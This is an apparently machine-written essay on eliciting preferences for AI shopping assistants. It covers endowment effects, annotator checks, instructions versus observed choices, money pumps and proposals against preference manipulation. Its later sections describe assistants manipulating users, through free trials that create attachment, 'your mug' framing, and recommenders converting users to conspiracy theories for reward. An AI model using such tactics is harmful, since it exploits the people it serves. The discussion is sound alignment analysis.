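| $3 | $3 | $7 |
| $4.58 | $4.58 | $4.58 |
| $7 | $7 | $3 |

The answers agree only if she minds losing mugs and losing money equally. Otherwise, the chooser question gives a price for one starting point, and the assistant needs some other reason to prefer that starting point.

Asking both questions also provides a fourth answer, which can test this model in a way that a selling price, a buying price and a chooser's price alone can't. If she switches at $4 when receiving, the model predicts that she will switch at $5.25 when handing back, so it is wrong about her if she consistently says $7.

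The assistant may have trouble asking either question of someone who already owns a mug, because she may still think of it as hers even when told to imagine that she doesn't have it. A real choice would be better, such as a shop offering her either a free mug or $5 off her next order, although she may value a second mug less than the first.

Annotators who compare two AI answers are also choosers, because they own neither answer. Their comparisons are suitable for training a model that writes text from scratch, but not an editing tool, whose users already have their own text.

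### Checks and what they cost

A developer can also build checks into her questions.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again later | Random error, or the lack of any opinion | The person has forgotten her first answer and hasn't changed her mind |
| Ask it in different words | A framing effect | Both versions mean the same thing |
| Ask for a buying price and a selling price | The size and direction of her own gap | She doesn't adjust the second price to match the first |
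| Change something that should matter | Answers that ignore the content | Everyone agrees which way the answer should move |
| Offer "no preference" and "can't tell" | Preferences that the question would have forced | People don't pick these to save effort |

Asking again can reveal carelessness as well as changing tastes. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who gave scores of 91 and 50 to the same AI response, which just repeated the prompt.

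Their PluriHarms analysis also included four pairs of prompts in which they judged one prompt to be more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. That person may have misread the scale, but the ratings are hard to explain as a difference in values. The bird survey used the same kind of check, but it described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%. People may have thought of both as small, which could explain the result.

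Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which answers shifted dramatically once people could say "I don't know." A developer who lets people decline to choose must decide how to treat those responses. Counting "no preference" as half a vote for each option pulls the options' scores together, which would be wrong for a woman who can't compare a mug with money. She might say "can't tell" when choosing between the mug and $5, and again between the mug and $6, and half votes would teach the model that $5 and $6 are worth the same. Dropping her answers avoids that error but leaves no record that she couldn't decide.

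Consistency checks cannot detect some misunderstandings. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently. The developer would have to interview them, or compare how different groups use the word, to discover that they interpret it differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that full checks would be expensive, but argue that a small set of repeated items could still be useful. They don't specify how small. The cost seems modest on a rough estimate. If a developer has 10,000 comparisons with one label each, repeating 500 of them increases the number of labels by 5%. Asking the same 500 again in different words brings the increase to 10%.

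Suppose people favour the same answer 68% of the time when they see the same question again, as they did in the three-day retest. With 500 repeats, the developer would know this rate to within about four percentage points. If agreement fell to 60% for the reworded questions, the difference would be about 2.6 times its standard error, so she could be fairly confident that the wording had an effect beyond random error.

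This precision depends on the number of repeats, not on their share of the data. In a dataset of a million comparisons, 500 randomly chosen repeats would give the same precision and add only 0.05% to the number of labels.

Measuring one person's consistency is much harder. An annotator who labels 200 comparisons would see only ten repeats at the 5% rate, so the margin of error for her agreement rate would be about 29 percentage points. An assistant with a single user would have to repeat far more than 5% of its questions, and the user would soon notice the repetition.

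### Teaching people to follow the model

A developer can also try to make people answer the way her model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery game that Knox and colleagues had used for their regret model. Participants learned how many points each event in the game was worth, then compared short clips of play. The researchers tried to shift their choices towards either the regret model or the standard points model, in which people favour the clip that collects more points.

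The researchers first displayed each clip's points or regret on the screen, with about 40 people in each group. This moved people's answers towards whichever model matched the number, although nobody had told them to use it. The method isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know what people wanted.

Training also moved people's answers towards the corresponding model. Ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the numbers and practised with feedback. In a further experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Training in points carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. People in the regret group reported more trouble focusing. Untrained people's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for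 improvement.

Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers significantly towards the points model, while asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. For a version of the game with an element of luck, the researchers wrote a question meant to favour a third model, based on how the player's prospects change during the clip. It did not significantly move answers towards that model, but did move them significantly towards regret. A developer therefore has to test a new wording before relying on it.

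These findings about training and wording are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Each group had only nine or ten people, who gave about 50 answers each, and the tests treated the answers as if they were independent.

An obvious objection to this approach is that it fits people to the model. If a developer trains people to follow a bad model, the model will predict their labels well, but the labels will no longer express what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how people express their preferences and leave the underlying reward function unchanged.

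The researchers could test part of this answer because the game's points defined good behaviour. Reward functions learned from the altered labels usually led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from ordinary labels. The exception was when people were trained to judge by points. They followed the points model more closely, but the reward functions learned from their labels performed comparatively poorly, so making people conform to a model doesn't guarantee that the developer learns the right goal.

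A developer could train users to ignore what they own, and their buying and selling prices might well converge, as they did after Plott and Zeiler's training. But nobody has assigned points to the mug, so she would have no score to check whether she had removed a mistake or taught people to leave out something they cared about.

The objection is no reason to prefer the control question either, since "Which path do you prefer?" is also a choice of wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers to different questions, such as one about outcomes and one about decisions. Both sets, like the mug owner's two prices, are useful if the developer keeps them apart.

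### Choices or written instructions

The assistant could also let its user explain what she wants in her own words, or learn from her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Then, with those choices still visible, she wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for her. She then made 13 new choices herself, and the researchers tested how well two agents, both using Claude Opus 4.5, predicted them. One agent saw only her earlier choices and the other saw only her instructions. The agents' decisions could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write carefully.

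| What the agent received | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions was statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. Two of the more difficult choices were enough to match the instructions. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

People seem to have struggled to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's earlier choices, the match rate rose to 73%, but Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long. Choices had a larger advantage among people who more often broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice between lotteries. Among people who never broke them in the first set of choices, the two agents performed about equally well.

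Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. However, the two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 questions, so luck would often decide which was more accurate, and even someone who understood both agents well could have picked the wrong one. Participants also greatly overestimated the difference between the agents, which is stronger evidence of poor judgment. Letting users pick their own method of elicitation is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

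Ellis and Huang's participants chose between lotteries from the same position both times, with no change in ownership, so their earlier choices were a good guide to later ones. An assistant that had watched the mug owner make 13 selling decisions might predict her next sale well but get her buying price wrong. For example, after seeing her refuse $6 for her mug, it might wrongly pay $6 for another one.

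A written instruction could work better than choices here. The sentence "Don't sell my mug for less than $7, and don't pay more than $3 for one" conveys what choices could show only if they included both buying and selling. But a person has to realise that her buying and selling prices differ before she can write that sentence. The people whose choices departed most from the standard theory were also the ones whose instructions performed worst relative to their choices, which is a reason to doubt that she would mention the difference. An experiment could settle this by giving half the participants the goods before they chose or wrote anything, and then testing the agents on both buying and selling.

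When the choices and the instructions conflict, which one an agent follows also depends on the AI model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both. On questions where the two implied different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A user who supplied both would not know which one her assistant would act on.

### Whether thinking longer helps

If people construct preferences while they answer, they might construct better ones with more time to think. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that real but unsettled views may become firmer with deliberation, but didn't test this.

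Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that people who like to think hard were about as susceptible to framing as everyone else when they saw only one version of a problem. When people answered both versions, those who like to think hard were more consistent than the others. This may be because even someone who thinks carefully about a single description considers mainly what that description brings to mind.

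In a 2004 study, James Druckman had people discuss framed problems in small groups. Framing effects largely disappeared when group members had read different versions of a problem, but held up better when they had all read the same version. Giving people the opposite wording also greatly reduced the effects, even without discussion.

These results suggest that seeing the other frame matters more than how much people think. They fit Johnson, Häubl and Keinan's reordering experiment, which removed the endowment effect. They also suggest that asking annotators to slow down would help little if they all see the question framed the same way.

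The mug owner's assistant could show her the other frame. Before selling, it could point out that she wants $7 for her mug but recently refused to pay $4 for one like it, and ask whether she would like to change either price. This assumes that her revised answer is better, not just more consistent. She might lower her selling price because she has thought of something new, or because she takes the question as a hint that $7 is too much. The assistant can reduce that risk by asking about both prices and offering to leave them as they are.

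She might accept that offer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who saw conflicts between their choices and their own rules left 37% of those conflicts in place. If the mug owner understands the difference between her two prices and keeps both, asking her again probably won't produce a single value, and the assistant will have to act on two.

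## How an AI should act when the answer depends on the frame

Suppose the woman's assistant can buy or sell mugs like hers for $5 each. She wants at least $7 for her own mug, would pay at most $3 for another, and stands by both answers. The assistant could use a single value for every trade, use $7 when selling and $3 when buying, or ask her each time.

| Price the assistant uses | If she owns a mug | If she doesn't | Who could complain |
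|---|---|---|---|
| $3 throughout | Sells it | Leaves it on the shelf | The owner, who wanted at least $7 |
| $7 throughout | Keeps it | Buys one | The buyer, who would pay at most $3 |
| $4.58 throughout | Sells it | Leaves it on the shelf | The owner, who wanted at least $7 |
| $7 to sell, $3 to buy | Keeps it | Leaves it on the shelf | Anyone who thinks the gap is a mistake, perhaps including her |
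| Her answer on the day | Does as she says | Does as she says | The woman, if the questions are constant or leading |

The $4.58 is the mug's value if she minds losing money as much as losing goods. At a price of $5, an assistant would make the same trades using either $4.58 or $3. At $4, an assistant using $3 would sell her mug, while one using $4.58 would keep it, or buy her one if she had none.

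If the assistant uses a single value, her starting point doesn't affect the outcome. She always ends up without a mug if the value is $3, and with one if it is $7. Standard theory requires this consistency, but the assistant achieves it by overriding one of her two instructions. If it uses both prices, it follows both instructions and leaves her with whatever she had.

### Which price gaps a trader can exploit

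Having two prices for one mug exposes the assistant to a money pump, the kind of trading cycle that left the stamp collector thirty cents poorer, only if it would buy the mug for more than it would sell it for. This assistant pays at most $3 for a mug and sells it for at least $7, so a trader who sells it a mug and then buys it back loses at least $4 each time.

An agent that sells a mug for $3 and buys it back for $7 loses $4 each time. If it starts with the mug and $40, after ten rounds it has the mug and no money. Tak and colleagues found selling prices below buying prices when they asked small language models to value ordinary goods. The researchers asked only for prices, but an agent that acted on such prices would lose money to anyone who noticed.

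*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) measures a money pump by what a trader could earn from a cycle of trades that leaves his own stock unchanged. For one good at two prices, the formula comes to

trader's profit = (p₁ − p₂) × (x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of mugs the agent takes at prices p₁ and p₂. The agent with reversed prices takes one mug at $7 and none at $3, which gives a profit of $4. The woman takes a mug at $3 and none at $7, which gives a loss of $4.

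This test can give a false positive if the records omit what she started with. Suppose a log shows she had a mug when the price was $6 and none when it was $4. The formula gives a profit of $2, but no trader could collect it, because at $6 she was keeping a mug she already owned and would have refused to buy one.

In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, between 15% and 30% of people would pay more for a lottery ticket than they would accept to sell it. An assistant that bought and sold at those prices could lose their money, so it should check both prices with them before trading.

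Even the mug owner is safe from exploitation only while nobody else controls her reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a woman who firmly expects to buy a mug for $6.90 will buy it, and if she then comes to expect to sell it for $3.10, she will sell it. A trader who could set her expectations before each trade would make $3.80 each time she bought and sold the mug.

### Incomplete preferences and the status quo

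One reason for an assistant to use both prices is to respect her loss aversion. Another is that it may not know what the mug is worth to her, or the mug may have no exact value to her. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley dropped the requirement that a person be able to compare every pair of options and added an inertia assumption, that she accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo.

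Bewley applied this rule to uncertainty about probabilities, but it also works for uncertainty about values. Suppose the assistant thinks the mug could be worth anything from $3 to $7 to her, and it trades only if she would be better off at every value in that range. It will then sell only above $7 and buy only below $3. These are the prices she gave, even though the assistant has assumed nothing about loss aversion.

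Deferring to the status quo can prevent a series of swaps from losing the user money. Suppose the assistant instead treated options it couldn't compare as equally good and swapped them freely. It might trade $6 of her money for a mug, and later trade the mug for $5. Neither swap looks bad by itself, but together they cost her a dollar. An assistant that keeps what she has unless the alternative is clearly better refuses the first swap.

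The assistant's choices will still look odd. It keeps the mug rather than take $6 when she owns the mug, and keeps $4 rather than buy the mug when she doesn't, as though it preferred $4 to $6. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argued that choices like these can be rational when the preferences behind them are incomplete. The pattern never leads her to accept $4 when she could have had $6, because the assistant can always compare two sums of money.

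The two reasons for using both prices have different implications when she has no status quo. Suppose a shop offers her a free mug or $5 off her next order. Bewley's rule gives no answer, because neither option is what she already has. In Gerasimou's (2015) model, a person with a single incomplete preference that doesn't depend on any reference point may stick with the status quo if there is one, and may put off choosing if there isn't. The equivalent for an assistant is to leave her mug alone when she has one, and to ask her about the shop's offer.

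### What the two-price rule costs

An assistant that trades only outside the gap will miss some trades worth making. Suppose gaining a mug is worth $3 to the woman and $6 to her neighbour, and that only giving up goods feels like a loss to either of them, with a λ of 2.33. She owns the mug and asks $7. He offers $6, so their assistants don't trade.

If the loss she would feel is a real part of her welfare, the assistants are right, because she would lose $7 of value in a sale and he would gain only $6. If that feeling is a mistake, a sale at $5 would have made her $2 better off and him $1 better off. He would also have kept the mug if he had started with it, since he would have asked about $14, so under this rule the mug stays with whoever gets it first.

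This matters more when the starting point is disputed. In the earlier factory example, assistants that respected both of the resident's prices for clean air would leave the air clean if she held the right to it and dirty if the factory did. The rule is a way to trade fairly from a given starting point, but it can't show that the starting point was fair.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the status quo is, and whoever chooses it also determines the outcome. Suppose she is at the end of a free trial of a music service that costs $5 a month, and she would again want $7 to give up a month of music but pay only $3 to get one. If the assistant treats the service as something she already has, it will let the subscription renew, because $5 is less than she would want for giving it up. If it treats the $5 as something she has, it will cancel, because $5 is more than she would pay for the service.

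### When to ask her

Asking avoids some of these problems, but not every question is worth her time. If the mug's price is $5, a wrong choice loses her at most $2, either by selling a mug she values at $7 or by keeping one she values at $3. If an interruption would bother her more than losing $2, the assistant should keep the mug without asking. Asking about a house is almost always worthwhile, because the gap between the two values could be hundreds of thousands of dollars.

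OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, currently ask about every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check each time. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI launched Wallet in November 2026 for US Pro subscribers and extended it in December to those on the cheaper Plus plan.

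Requiring approval lets the user decide on each purchase, but an agent can still influence the frame in which she decides. By the time she sees a total, the agent may have spent an hour finding the item, called it "your mug" and told her when it will arrive. She might therefore expect to own it, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model that expectation would raise the most she is willing to pay.

### When the assistant moves the reference point

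An assistant that can change a user's reference point can create a preference and then satisfy it. Suppose it arranges a week's free trial of a mug, after which she can return it or pay $5. Before the trial, the mug was worth $3 to her. After a week she thinks of it as hers and wouldn't give it up for less than $7, so she pays the $5. The assistant has left her $2 worse off by her preferences before the trial, but $2 better off by her preferences afterwards.

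Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function that scores every step. In their version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The AI system's actions can change that state. The developer therefore has to choose which state's reward function to use before anyone can say which behaviour is best.

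One natural choice is to score each moment by how the person feels at that moment. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective.

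Scoring everything by the person's final state is even riskier, because it ignores her earlier objections. This has been compared to RLHF, where annotators judge an answer after reading it. A shopping assistant would have the same incentive if its developer trained it on satisfaction ratings collected a week after delivery. All the ratings would come from owners, so the assistant could raise its score by getting more products into people's homes on trial.

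Scoring everything by her initial preferences rules out the mug trial, but the assistant would then go on serving those preferences after she had thought better of them. This approach also doesn't remove all influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

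Developers could prevent some manipulation by making an assistant plan only one step ahead. This would stop it from arranging the mug trial, which takes a week to have an effect, but not from using influence that works immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to avoid it. A phrase like "your mug" could also work within a single step.

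### Acting only when every version of her agrees

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. ParetoUD, the most cautious objective they propose themselves, allows a course of action only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the courses that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another.

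For the mug, this gives the two-price rule again. The owner's reward function allows a sale only at $7 or more, and the buyer's allows a purchase only at $3 or less, so the assistant makes no trade at prices in between. The objective also blocks the free trial, because her pre-trial self would lose $2. It also blocks a trick that Reck and Seibold's approach did not easily rule out, in which the assistant persuades her to stop thinking of the mug as hers and then sells it for $5. Her unpersuaded self would still count that sale as a loss.

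The drawback of this safety is that an action is ruled out if she would object to it in any state she could reach. If a sufficiently sentimental sales pitch could make her value the mug at $100, the assistant is not allowed to sell it for $50, even if nobody ever makes the pitch. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings inaction may be the only permitted option, and that inaction is hard to define, which is the same difficulty as with the music subscription.

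A deeper limitation is that the mathematics provides no way to tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story around the Bob example, while keeping all the numbers the same, can make the influence seem desirable. The mug trial also fits two stories, and her prices before and after are the same in both. If she was only unsure what a mug was worth to her, a week's use may have taught her that it is worth $7. If she simply became attached to it, the assistant made her a customer by changing what she wants.

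### Limits on how far an assistant may change her

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think aiming for no influence is hopeless, since any system people use regularly will affect what they want. They propose letting an AI system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it changes her. Their model separates what the system does from how it presents things. Buying a mug is an action, while a pre-ticked box or the words "your mug" belong to what they call the interaction structure. The distinction is useful because a company's designers may control the pre-ticked box even when the AI system chooses the mug.

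They suggest five constraints:

- The system shouldn't set her short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- She should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

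The endorsement rule has the same weakness as scoring by the final state, because the woman who has grown attached to her mug will approve of the trial afterwards. Kanwal and Tran need the limit on influence to rule out such a trial. Suppose the assistant measures her preferences by the price she puts on a mug and compares the result with what it would have been without the trial. The trial raises her price from $3 to $7, a change of $4, so a limit of $1 would forbid it.

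As they have written it, though, this limit only compares her average preferences under the system with her average preferences under the baseline. A sales technique that was equally likely to raise her price by $2 or lower it by $2 would leave the average unchanged, so the limit would allow it. They also describe one part of the limit as a cap on the speed of change, but the formula caps her distance from the baseline at every moment, so it would also stop a change that took twenty years.

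The rule about beliefs forbids less than it might seem to. Telling her truthfully that mugs sell for $5 could lower her asking price, and the rule sensibly allows that. It also allows calling it "your mug", which needn't give her any false belief.

Kanwal and Tran say they haven't fixed the baseline, the limits or the way to measure preferences. They criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it becomes trivial. That criticism seems too harsh in the mug case, where ParetoUD still permits every trade outside the gap. Their proposal would allow more, but nobody can tell whether it allows the free trial until someone specifies the missing details.

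Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering records what a person would choose but not why, so it can't distinguish a change she would endorse on reflection from one produced by pressure or manipulation. Measuring preferences more accurately wouldn't solve this. Fixes such as counting only fully informed preferences rely on a value judgment that the preferences themselves don't supply. A man who comes to treasure his home over thirty years and a woman who becomes attached to a mug in a week might both double their asking prices, and the prices alone don't show that his reasons are better. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's reasons and values directly, but they describe this approach as still mostly theoretical.

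### Keeping predictions apart from the value judgment

Since people disagree about whether ownership should count, a developer could keep that question out of the training. One part of the assistant would predict what the woman will say in each frame, such as how likely she is to accept $5 for a mug she owns. A separate rule would determine which frame matters for a given trade. If the developer or the user changed her mind about the endowment effect, she could revise the rule without retraining the predictor.

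Pooling the frames during training removes the information an AI needs to tell how the answer depends on the frame. Suppose 90% of owners and 20% of non-owners choose a mug over $5. A developer who records both rates can still calculate the 55% average for an even mix, but can't recover the two rates from the average alone.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a general argument for this kind of separation. His question is whether to train a predictor to be accurate and apply the user's priorities afterwards, or to build the priorities into the training. Suppose an unwanted purchase costs the woman $4 and a missed one costs her $1. An assistant with accurate probabilities should buy only if the chance that she wants the item is at least

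4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

A developer could instead make mistakes about unwanted purchases count four times as much in training, and have the assistant buy whenever the model's output is above 50%. The decisions would be identical if the model learned the same things either way, but changing the penalties also changes what it learns. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she wants each item in one half of the possible purchases, and a 90% chance for each item in the other half. Suppose also that the weighted training makes the model treat them all as one group with an average probability of 75%, which no later adjustment can separate. The assistant will then buy nothing, although buying an item from the 90% group has an expected cost of 40 cents and skipping it has an expected cost of 90 cents.

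Gans proves that separation is at least as good for every decision a user might face if building in priorities reduces the reward for learning finer distinctions and the resulting predictors can be ranked from more to less informative. For the most common kind of weighting, the first condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 0.25 satisfy it, but weights of 4 and 1 don't, even though the ratio is the same, because larger weights also increase the overall reward for learning.

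Separation can also be the worse choice if using the predictions takes effort. Suppose a tool with built-in priorities loses a user 20 cents' worth of accuracy but gives her half a bit less information to process. Provided she would use either tool, the simpler one is better for her if she would pay more than 40 cents to avoid processing one bit. This objection is weak when an assistant applies the rule itself. It is stronger when she has to read a table of probabilities for every frame before each purchase, but Gans points out that a simple display on top of an accurate predictor would often solve that problem too.

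He treats RLHF as a way of building priorities into a language model. RLHF improves the model's answers if the priorities are stable and the reward model is correct. If the priorities vary, training the model strongly enough towards one set makes it worse at serving the others than a system that generates many answers and picks one once the user's priorities are known. Priorities vary, for example, when people disagree about whether ownership matters.

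Gans's setting fits the prediction half of the problem reasonably well, because his main theorem is about predicting yes-or-no facts, such as whether she will accept $5 as an owner. He notes that if the decision also depends on something else the user can observe, the comparison generally has to hold separately for each value of it. Ownership is one such factor, so a developer would need to check that separate training gives better predictions for both owners and non-owners, not just on average.

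His user already knows how bad her mistakes would be, so she only has to decide when to give the machine that value judgment. But the mug owner's assistant doesn't know whether selling at $5 is a mistake, and it can't find out from any observation. His proof also assumes that a prediction doesn't change the payoffs. That assumption fails if the assistant tells its user it will probably find a cheap mug, because the expectation may change how she feels about not getting one.

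A predictor that knows about frames could also make manipulation easier. The assistant could use it to learn that she is far more likely to choose the mug once she owns it, and an assistant rewarded for completed purchases would then have an incentive to arrange a free trial first. The rule that decides which frame counts therefore also has to restrict which frames the assistant may create. For the trial, a reasonable default is to judge the purchase by the $3 she would have paid beforehand, unless she asked for the trial to find out whether she liked the mug.
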